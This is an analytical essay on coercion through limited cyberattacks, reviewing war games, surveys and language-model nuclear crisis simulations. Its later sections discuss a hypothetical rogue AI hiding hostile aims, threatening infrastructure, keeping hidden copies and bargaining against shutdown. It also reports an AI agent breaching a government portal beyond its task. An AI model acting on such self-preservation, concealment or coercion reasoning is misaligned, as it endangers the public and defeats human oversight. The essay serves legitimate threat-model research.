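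Denying an attack can reduce the desire for revenge even when the denial is unconvincing. *Denying the obvious* describes three survey experiments in which Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence of who was responsible, but those who also read a denial from the attacker were less inclined to escalate. The experiments tested whether this was because a denial lets both sides save face, makes the attack less insulting or leaves some doubt.

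The attack on the ships was physical, so this kind of protection isn't limited to cyberattacks. It is also awkward for a coercer to use, because a government that denies an attack can't publicly threaten to repeat it if the target refuses its demands, although it could do so in private.

### What players chose in war games

Some war games involve people who are closer than the general public to those who decide how to respond to an attack. Schneider analysed games that the Naval War College held each year from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The players faced a crisis and could use any of their country's diplomatic, economic or military tools. In her account for the Council on Foreign Relations, players in five of the six games launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. They were also restrained when others attacked them. Kreps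 and Schneider wrote that, in crisis games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to respond with military force.

In her 2018 slides, Schneider noted that war games had produced no evidence that cyber operations were an effective signal. It was difficult to link an action to its effect, and cyber operations were prone to being "cheap talk", messages so easy to send that they prove nothing. However, free-play games may be bad at detecting a signal that works, because the organisers did not send the same message by two different means and compare the responses.

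In 2017 Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game for the Navy in which people from private companies dealt with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They made almost 50 requests for government help over two days. According to War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, only seven were for help from the Defense Department, and three of those seven were for retaliation, after a major attack on the electricity and nuclear sectors. Company managers have little reason to plan foreign policy, so the game is better evidence of what operators need after an attack than of how a president would react.

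Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer later ran a war game about nuclear weapons with 580 players, which they report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Players who feared that hackers could disable their nuclear forces did not rush to use them first. The researchers were more worried about players who were overconfident in a cyber weapon of their own, because those players planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. The game did not test whether fear of a cyberattack made players more willing to give way.

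Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used simulations and surveys to study how people respond to a military crisis when they have a wide range of options. In their Atlantic Council paper *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), they argued that cyber operations could help control such crises, because participants more often than not used them to de-escalate. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, objected that this was an extrapolation, since the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. A player may choose a cyber operation because it seems milder than an airstrike, but whether it calms the crisis depends on how the other side interprets it.

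CSIS ran the three most relevant recent games, which dealt with destructive attacks on American power and water systems. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the president's cabinet (Harding 2025, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*). At the end of each game, the organisers asked whether the United States was at war.

| Scenario | Deaths from the cyberattack | Certainty about the attacker | Players who said "at war" | Uses of "kinetic" in discussion |
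|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia suspected of blacking out major cities | A handful, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| China suspected of poisoning Chicago's water | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 | 6 |
| Iran breaches the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 | 20 |

Only players in the Iran game moved straight to large military strikes. In the Russia game, where millions had lost heating in winter, most players thought the country was at war but considered fairly limited measures, such as sending troops to Poland or attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa. Whether people think the country is at war is therefore a poor guide to how much force they would use.

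The games can't show why the responses differed, because the number of deaths, the certainty about the attacker and the attacker's military strength all changed together. Russia and China have large nuclear arsenals, and players in those games worried about starting a world war. China was also blockading Taiwan. Harding acknowledges these problems and proposes 30 to 40 further games to separate the causes. Even the mildest scenario, in which power cuts lasted for days, was far worse than a demonstrative attack.

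The discussions nevertheless show how a target might interpret limited harm. One player in the Russia game argued that Moscow had chosen a cyberattack because it wanted an aggressive option that would not start a war. In the earlier model, this inference lowers *r*, the chance that the attacker would do great harm after a refusal. Another player objected that if the United States accepted this reasoning, Russia could do as it liked. When the organisers asked about the attacker's intent, most players in all three games said it didn't matter. If real officials think the same way, an attacker who limits the damage to send a message can't count on them to look for it.

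### Wanting revenge and being willing to concede

In Kreps and Schneider's survey, support for airstrikes was 13 percentage points lower after the deadly cyberattack than after the conventional one. This difference doesn't show whether people who opposed airstrikes wanted to give in, preferred sanctions, or simply wanted the power back on. Cyberattacks would look like a promising means of coercion if the lower support reflected a desire for concessions, but if people preferred sanctions instead, the attacker would only have avoided some risk.

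Cyberattacks provoke less anger, which makes it easier for a leader to concede, but they may not coerce better if they also cause less fear. In the earlier model's last example, a missile strike created a threat worth 32 but raised the cost of conceding to 40, so the target refused. Suppose that a hack with the same effects is half as frightening and makes conceding half as costly. The threat is then worth 16 and conceding costs 20, so the target still refuses. With these numbers, the hack does better only if it reduces the cost of conceding proportionally more than it reduces the fear.

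The railway experiment offers some support for the idea that fear and anger affect people's desire to retaliate differently. All four news reports made viewers angrier and more anxious than people who had seen no report, even when the attackers had only stolen money. Anger helped to explain why people wanted to retaliate, but anxiety did not. The increase that anger explained was small, about a tenth of a point on the six-point scale for cyberattacks. An attack could in principle frighten people without making them want revenge, although the experiment did not measure whether frightened viewers wanted to concede.

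Another result from that experiment suggests that a small demonstration could make a threat less frightening. People who had seen no news report wanted to retaliate about as much as those who had seen one about a lethal conventional attack. In a follow-up with 737 participants, Shandler and colleagues found that this was because people who were asked how their country should respond to an unspecified attack had imagined one with many casualties. A government that has been imagining a national blackout might similarly be relieved if a hacker stopped only one town's pump for two hours. This is only a possibility, because the follow-up did not study threats.

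Shandler thinks minor cyberattacks can be very frightening because people don't understand them or know who is behind them. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), he says that even a small one can change how people vote or persuade them to give up civil liberties for security. His example is an incident at a Florida water plant that the press reported as a major cyberattack but that turned out to be an employee's mistake. People can evidently become alarmed about their water when no one has attacked it, so alarm alone doesn't show that they have understood a threat.

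Frightened people also tend to want protection, which isn't usually what a foreign coercer wants. Shandler and colleagues cite earlier research on terrorism in which fear and anxiety raised support for precautions such as surveillance and lowered support for military action. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues have since studied support for surveillance after cyberattacks in several countries, in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024). *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experiment on nuclear threats, found that explicit Russian threats made Britons more willing to increase defence spending, and better defences would weaken later threats.

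Loss of trust in the government is harder to assess. In *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Political Violence at a Glance), Shandler and two colleagues draw on dozens of experiments to argue that even attacks that damage nothing can reduce trust and encourage both violent and isolationist attitudes. Those attitudes would push a government in opposite directions. If Iran wanted the United States to leave a war, American isolationism would help, but a public more inclined to violence might demand heavier bombing. A president who had lost voters' trust might also find it harder to win support for any policy, including a concession.

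### Studies that come closer to measuring concessions

In each CSIS game, the attacker struck infrastructure to distract the United States from a crisis abroad, so the games were a rough test of whether such an attack would achieve its aim. The distraction mostly failed in the China game. Players mentioned Chicago 11 times and Taiwan 50 times, and they prepared to send forces to the region even though the attacker had poisoned thousands of Americans. The Iran game went worse for the attacker because the players immediately wanted to strike back.

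The attacker had a little more success in the Russia game. Players spent some of their time on recovery at home, and one ridiculed the idea of telling Americans who were freezing or in hospital that the government would respond by getting involved in Ukraine again. A coercer would hope for this kind of domestic pressure. But the objection came from one player out of ten, after a blackout much longer than those in Ukraine or Minnesota, and nobody in the scenario had offered to stop the attacks if the United States stayed out.

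Researchers surveyed American adults and asked them to choose between conceding and retaliating in response to hypothetical attacks on the United States. The survey compared conventional with nuclear weapons, so its results don't show how people would respond to a cyberattack.

Tantalus, a game developed by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, lets researchers see when players change their minds. Three players each lead an imaginary country and try to build up its economy while fending off the others. A game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, and in each round players plan an action, exchange threats, revise their plans if they wish and then carry them out (Sandia Lab News, 2024). If a player plans an attack and drops it after a relevant threat, the researchers can see that deterrence worked, which is almost impossible to observe in real life.

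*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports that, across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. Booth and Reddie attribute the difference to how players perceived the two kinds of threat, rather than to doubts about the other side's ability to carry out its cyber threats. The weaker effect of cyber threats isn't very surprising, since a nuclear strike does much more damage, and the games don't show how a cyber threat would compare with the threat of a few missiles.

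Players were equally likely to back down whether they had been planning a cyberattack or a conventional one. Yet they tried to deter cyberattacks much less often, apparently because they considered them inevitable. *Wargames as Data* (2023), which gives preliminary results from the research, suggests that players were also less likely to make a threat if it might reveal something about a cyber capability. This modestly supports Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that secrecy makes cyber weapons hard to use as threats.

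Tantalus measures deterrence, which Schelling thought was easier than compellence, and its players can drop a planned move without voters watching. The published results cover only threats and don't compare threats made after a small attack with threats made without one. A direct test of demonstrative attacks would randomly assign players to face a short outage, a missile strike with similar damage, or no attack, then make the same demand of all of them and record how many gave in.

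## Experiments on threats made by AI systems

No AI system is known to have attacked a power grid or water supply to coerce a government. A language model probably wrote part of the software that hackers used against Poland's energy facilities in 2025, but people ran that operation. The evidence on how AI systems make and respond to threats therefore comes from simulations, most of them about nuclear war, in which language models play national leaders or advise them.

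### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 in total. The crises included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

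On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and then produced a signal and an action. In the signal, the model announced what it intended to do and under what conditions it would do more. The action was what its country actually did, and it did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. Payne could therefore compare every threat with what the model went on to do, which historians can rarely do with real governments.

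The models chose their actions from 30 options. They saw only a description of each one, but the game gave it a hidden score.

| Kind of action | Options | Hidden score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession or withdrawal | 8 | −95 to −5 | A symbolic gesture of restraint, complete surrender |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, limited air strikes, all-out conventional war |
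| Nuclear pressure short of use | 4 | 125 to 350 | Moving weapons forward, a nuclear demonstration |
| Limited nuclear use and threats against cities | 5 | 450 to 950 | A strike on a military target, a final warning |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The list of options includes no cyberattack and nothing like a brief blackout. The closest equivalents are a limited air strike, which is listed in the same option as artillery fire across the border, and a nuclear demonstration, which is either a test in the atmosphere or a remote detonation.

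The player with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a player who got far enough ahead won. A nuclear demonstration scored 250 and all-out conventional war only 100, so a player could gain territory by testing a bomb even if the test didn't frighten the rival. Payne's results also group demonstrations with other nuclear actions. His game therefore can't show whether a demonstration persuades a rival to give in.

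### How often the threats worked

Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them, Claude 34 and Gemini the other ten. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 threats (27%). The rate was 29% for Claude's threats and 27% for GPT-5.2's. This gap doesn't show a real difference between the models, because with only 34 threats, chance alone could move Claude's rate by about 15 percentage points either way.

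It is hard to tell whether 27% is low, because Payne doesn't report how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Some of the 77 might have de-escalated anyway. The count may also understate deterrence. Some threats warned a rival not to advance any further, and a rival that then stayed where it was had arguably complied. Payne counted that as a failure, grouping these rivals with those that escalated.

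No model chose any of the eight concessions or withdrawals in any game, even when it de-escalated. The mildest action any of them took was returning its forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of all moves. Payne suggests that training may have made the models more able to escalate than to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules and briefings suggest a simpler explanation for why all three models refused to make concessions. A player who conceded while its rival pressed on would lose territory, and several briefings warned that backing down would look weak and encourage other challengers. Payne responds to the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models by noting that they behaved very differently from one another under identical briefings. This is a good answer where the models differed, but the setup they shared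 could easily have caused them all to refuse concessions.

Nuclear actions did no better than verbal threats. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, which ranged from announcements and demonstrations to actual attacks. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 18% in his main text and 14% in an appendix. Milder nuclear steps therefore seem to have worked slightly better than attacks, but again there is no baseline.

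### Judging a threat by past conduct

Payne found that the models judged a threat by whether the rival had acted on earlier ones. GPT-5.2 made threats on most of its turns, but in games without a deadline it seldom followed through. After GPT-5.2 made two nuclear bluffs, Claude wrote that its rival's credibility was "shattered". Claude made threats much less often. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, and usually went further than it had announced when they were higher. According to Payne, this taught Claude's rivals to take its warnings seriously.

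The game encouraged this kind of reasoning. Every turn, it showed each player the rival's last five signals beside the actions that followed, marked whether they matched, and prompted the player to rate the rival's credibility. Governments have to compile such a record themselves, which is harder when the attacker is anonymous.

The evidence that past conduct affected the outcome of a threat is weaker. Rivals backed down at almost the same rate for GPT-5.2 and Claude, though they should have done so more often for Claude if they had learned to take its threats more seriously. They also gave GPT-5.2 the top rating for resolve 51% of the time, against 46% for Claude. Payne's explanation is that they trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back, as it usually did. He adds that nuclear deterrence rarely succeeded, and that when it did, the player using it had already shown it would act. That would suggest a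 real attack works better than a verbal threat, but he doesn't give the numbers needed to check his claim.

An opponent's past conduct could also be a poor guide to what it will do next. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, because it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes just after Gemini had dismissed its warnings as a bluff. The game's accident simulation then turned the strikes into all-out war. A government that had seen a hacker stop after several brief outages could make the same mistake of dismissing a threat if the hacker became desperate.

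### Newer models and other games

Earlier war games used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists cyberattacks among the actions open to those models, but Rivera and colleagues did not measure whether an attack made a rival give in.

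*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two are newer than the Claude and Gemini models in Payne's games. Each model read descriptions of crises and advised a nuclear-armed state whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2%.

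At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. This figure is not directly comparable with the benchmark's result, because a game contains many decisions and a single decision to use nuclear weapons is enough for it to count. But much of the difference may also be because the benchmark had no rival, no territory to lose and no deadline. The benchmark measures how readily models recommend threats, but not whether the threats would work, because nobody responds to them.

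*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) came closer to measuring whether a target gives in. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in 3,604 games about American efforts to acquire Greenland. The United States acquired the island peacefully in 1.9% of them. Raising the possibility of American coercion in the prompt made all eight models more escalatory and halved the chance of a peaceful outcome. Giving up territory is a very large concession, however, so the results are little evidence of what a threat could achieve with a smaller demand. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents told to coerce the other side in a scheduling negotiation got the slot they wanted in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% of the talks ended without a deal.

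### Threats that a machine would carry out

The British experiment in which explicit Russian threats raised support for defence spending also tested whether people find a threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. They all read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

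Everyone first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one version of this threat, Russian commanders would await Putin's decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

In the first survey, people put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the launch would be automatic. They were also more opposed to crossing Putin's line. The second survey used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

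MPs responded differently. They put the chance of a launch at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if the launch was automatic, so automation made the threat barely more credible. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the launch was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

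In the earlier model, the excuse would lower *C*, the loss from conceding, and leave the chance of harm unchanged. An attacker might then gain from automation even if officials found its threat no more believable. But this result comes from only 117 MPs and concerns a threat of nuclear attack, so it is weak evidence about what a government would do after a brief outage.

The AI in this experiment has no aims of its own. Putin uses it to tie his hands, in Fearon's sense, by giving up the option to back down. An AI that made its own threats could still back down, so to tie its hands it would have to give up that option and convince the target that it had done so. In the experiment, British and American intelligence agencies provided the evidence by confirming that the system was switched on.

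### What role-play can show about a model's aims

Payne's models made threats after he told them to lead a country in a crisis with a nuclear rival. One leader's biography called him cunning and unpredictable and said he had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. A model's threat of nuclear war in that role shows that it can reason about threats and will make them in a game, but not that it would be inclined to coerce anyone outside the game.

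Other results suggest that the models were following their roles. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a sample of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If a model had a settled preference for nuclear threats, its answers would presumably vary less with the country it was advising.

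The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. They cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Closely related models also differed in an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to strike a missile battery depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians who would die, while Claude Opus 5.5's did not.

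Payne made his models write out their reasoning before they acted, and some of it predicted their behaviour well. Claude wrote that it wanted to threaten strategic nuclear war without starting one, and it never went beyond the threat. But in open-ended games GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. League and Dawson, who ran a war game between two AI-led nuclear states, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows the source of such escalation.

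Researchers can use these simulations to study strategy without settling whether models behave as human leaders or states do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for instance, doesn't claim that they do. The simulations are also useful as warnings, because a model that makes skilful threats when told to could make them for someone who wants to coerce a government.

A model's restraint in a game is no more reliable than its aggression as evidence of what it would do elsewhere. GPT-5.2 appeared too cautious for nuclear war in Payne's open-ended games, but not when the games had a deadline. Researchers would learn more about a model's own aims by giving it an ordinary task that it could complete honestly, with no rival to defeat, and checking whether it made threats anyway and kept making them when the wording and stakes changed.

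## How far the record carries over to an AI

The attackers in the record were people, such as Russian officers, Iranian hackers and ransomware gangs. If one of them used an AI as a tool, the record would still apply fairly directly, because the target would face a human adversary with familiar aims. The record is a poorer guide to an AI that pursued its own aims without any government's orders. Such an AI would find some of the conditions for coercion easier to meet than a state does, and others much harder.

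### Who sent the message, and what it asks for

An AI would have more trouble than a state convincing officials that it had caused an outage. In November 2026, a run of breakdowns in the United States raised suspicions about AI. Within a week, faults hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified NSA network, and another at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, linked the outages to panic buying. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported conspiracy theories on social media. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were connected or deliberate, and Microsoft said AI had played no part in its outage.

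AI had an indirect role in the failure of the NSA's network. AI tools had found serious flaws in widely used software, and engineers were hurrying to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the network failed because some systems did not restart properly after such a patch.

If an AI had caused one of these outages as a warning, officials would probably have blamed another bad update. An AI that had done nothing could also have claimed responsibility for all of them. To prove responsibility, a real attacker would have to send a message containing details that only the attacker could know. Language models write fluently and can negotiate at any hour, so stating a demand would be easy. Officials would still have to decide whether the writer was an AI or a person posing as one. A state might well pose as an AI so that the victim would have no country to retaliate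 against.

Guessing an AI's demand from its attack would be even harder than it was in Minnesota, where officials could at least look to the war with Iran. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the nearest real case involving an AI. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or kept its access. The government learned of the breach nearly 12 weeks later, when OpenAI emailed it. No one has reported any coercive purpose, but an analyst who had found the intrusion first, without knowing the agent's task, could easily have suspected a foreign spy.

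The attacker's identity mattered a great deal to players in a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, although Blagden argued that a target needs to know an attacker's interests more than its identity. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which a total of 50 players acted as the president's senior security advisers. About a third were current or former American officials. In the scenario, cyberattacks on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, which they could hardly do while also moving to pre-empt China.

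In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attacks and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. The players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology before trying to talk to them. The agents did not communicate or make any demands, so the players never had to decide whether to concede. The attacks were also far worse than a demonstration. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence of how a government would answer an ultimatum, though it is good evidence of how much confusion a silent AI would cause.

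### Showing what it can do

AI systems have become much better at attacking simulated industrial equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute built a seven-step test in which a model attacks an industrial control system. In the institute's results up to February 2026, the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. By May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, one model had completed all seven steps in three of its ten attempts.

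On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network in every completed run. The models had no human help, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

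Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company that produces commercial research, not a power station as its name might suggest, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's industrial test was easier in one important respect, because it had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. An AI could plausibly disrupt a badly protected waterworks today, as people did in July by using default passwords. The tests don't establish that it could cause a long blackout in a well-defended grid.

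A government would probably learn more from a demonstrative attack by an AI than from one by a state, because officials know less about the AI to begin with. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. Nobody can judge them from earlier wars, and many people may assume that AIs will never be more than obedient tools. He uses a standard bargaining model in which two sides dispute resources that a war would partly destroy.

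Suppose, using invented numbers, that what the AI and humanity are contesting is worth 1 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If both sides give the AI a 30% chance of winning, the AI expects 0.24 from fighting (0.3 × 0.8) and humanity expects 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8). These add up to 0.80, so a settlement can leave both better off than a war would. But if the AI puts its chance at 50% and officials put it at 10%, the AI expects 0.40 and humanity 0.72. The total is 1.12, which is more than there is to share, so no settlement can satisfy both. A demonstration that raised the officials' estimate to 30% would lower the total to 0.96 and make a settlement possible.

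This argument for demonstrations has some force, but Goldstein's paper also gives a reason to doubt it. He expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, and a side that sees its rival growing stronger has a motive to fight before it falls further behind. An attack on a waterworks could convince a government that an AI was dangerous and, for that reason, that destroying it would be easier now than later.

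### Resolve without voters or soldiers

States show resolve by risking soldiers, money or a leader's reputation. An AI has no voters to disappoint, so it can't commit itself through a public ultimatum in the way Fearon described, but it may not need to. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats AI systems as their makers' property, and that a company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram one whose goals conflict with its own. An AI in that position already expects to lose everything, so the threat of further punishment would do little to deter it. Officials who accepted this reasoning would readily believe that the AI would carry out its threat.

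People threatened by an AI might believe a small threat more readily than a large one. An AI runs on electricity, and its data centres need cooling. It could stop pumps in a few towns without disrupting its own operation, but a long national blackout could shut down many of the computers it depends on. Russia did not depend on the Ukrainian grid when its hackers cut off power there.

An AI could in theory prove its intentions in ways that no president can. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers agents that restrict their own future choices, for example by handing decisions to a successor, and let the other side verify the restriction. An AI might show officials a program that would automatically continue the attacks if they refused its demands and stop them if they conceded. The officials would have to check that this program was really in control and that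 no other copy of the AI could override it. That would be very difficult at present, since nobody can reliably read a system's plans from its inner workings.

### Promises that no court could enforce

Assurance is probably an AI's weakest point. Like the criminals who promise to delete stolen data, it could keep copies of whatever it had agreed to give up. Salib and Goldstein argue that courts could enforce small bargains between people and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for research, if the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They think the gains from many such trades would eventually make peace worth more to both sides than conflict. But they accept that no court could enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. People would also be reluctant to trade with an AI that had just attacked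 a water supply.

The AI would have as much reason to distrust the government. If it demanded that nobody switch it off, officials could agree and then break their word as soon as engineers found a safe way to shut it down. To protect itself, the AI would have to keep its threat in place, and officials would take that as a sign that more demands were coming. Goldstein notes that a bargain over an off switch is especially hard to reach because whoever gives way is weaker in the next dispute. A demand for more computing power raises the same difficulty, though a demand for money might raise less of it.

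### Surviving the response

A state that provokes a rival can survive losing soldiers, trade or a power station, but retaliation against an AI could easily mean destroying it. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, players wanted to attack the rogue agents but weren't sure how. Smith and colleagues report suggestions ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

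An AI has no cities or civilians for a government to threaten. This protects it from the usual forms of pressure, but Goldstein thinks it also makes an unlimited conflict more likely. Countries have sometimes kept wars limited because each could hurt the other's population and both recognised the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on gas. He doubts humans and AIs would find equivalents. He adds that some data centres are inside cities, so bombing them could kill many people.

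An AI could also lose two kinds of access. The first is its way into the utility. If Sulmeyer is right about the shortage of expert labour, an AI might replace this faster than human hackers could, though defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses. The second is its access to the computers it runs on, a risk that states don't face. If a Ukrainian utility expelled Russian hackers, they could go back to their office and try again.

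### Giving itself away

Russia and Iran were already known to be hostile when the power failed in Ukraine and the pump stopped in Braham. An AI might hide its hostility until it attacked, while companies trusted it with their code and accounts. It would lose that trust after the attack, and engineers would search related models for the same aims.

In Salib and Goldstein's argument, an AI expects its owners to shut it down anyway, so it would lose nothing by revealing its aims if they already knew that those aims conflicted with theirs. If they don't know, it can keep working, and it gains by waiting if its abilities or access are growing. Green and Long advised states to conceal a unique capability that an adversary could counter once it knew about it, and an AI's hidden aims fit that description well.

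OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website had an apparently harmless purpose, but it still led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A deliberate threat would presumably bring a stronger reaction.

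An AI might still choose a demonstration if it expected its owners to discover or retrain it soon. A small attack would leave intact the power, water and networks the AI needed. The attack might also divide people over how to respond, as the Minnesota attacks set Trump against Walz. Many businesses would be reluctant to give up useful AI systems over a two-hour water outage in one town. In the RAND exercise, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines the agents might control, while others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed. Such arguments could give an AI more time, but a divided government won't necessarily make concessions.

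An AI would probably face a stronger response than a state would. Utilities would repair the weakness, companies would shut systems down, and governments that normally oppose each other would have a reason to cooperate. In every run of the RAND exercise, players thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital once they knew an AI was responsible. But that is easy to say in a two-hour exercise, and the worldwide attack in the scenario was a much better reason to cooperate than one stopped pump would be. After a small demonstration, Washington and Beijing might just as easily suspect each other of controlling the AI. Even so, a state that attacks a rival can usually count on some other governments to stay out of the dispute, and an AI would have less reason to expect that.

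### Two hypothetical AIs

The combined effect of these advantages and weaknesses depends largely on where the AI runs. In the earlier model, a target concedes when k × (r − a) × H is greater than C, where *k* is capability, *r* is the chance of harm after a refusal, *a* is the chance of harm after a concession, *H* is the harm and *C* is the loss from conceding. The table applies this model to an AI confined to one data centre and to one with hidden copies in many places. The values are again invented, and H is 100 throughout.

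| Situation | k | r | a | C | k × (r − a) × H | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre, before anyone can cut it off | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 64 | Concedes |
| One data centre, once its operators can cut it off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | Refuses |
| Hidden copies that nobody can monitor | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | Refuses |
| Hidden copies whose promise the target can verify | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 49 | Concedes |
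| The same copies demand an end to human control | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 60 | 49 | Refuses |

Both AIs have a high *r* because an AI that expects shutdown has little to lose by carrying out its threat. The confined AI can also give fairly good assurance, since its operators can watch it and switch it off if it breaks its word. But because they can switch it off, they have no need to bargain. With *k* at 0.1, the threat could never be worth more than 10, however determined and trustworthy the AI was.

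The AI with hidden copies survives the response, but the target can't tell whether all the copies have stopped. If the target refuses, it can expect harm of 63 (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). If it concedes, it loses 20 and can still expect harm of 49, for a total of 69. If a thorough search for the copies would lower *k* from 0.7 to 0.3, the expected harm after a refusal would fall from 63 to 27. The search would then be worth up to 36, nearly twice the 20 that the AI demanded. An attacker that is feared but can't be trusted to stop therefore mostly gives its target a reason to spend money on removing it.

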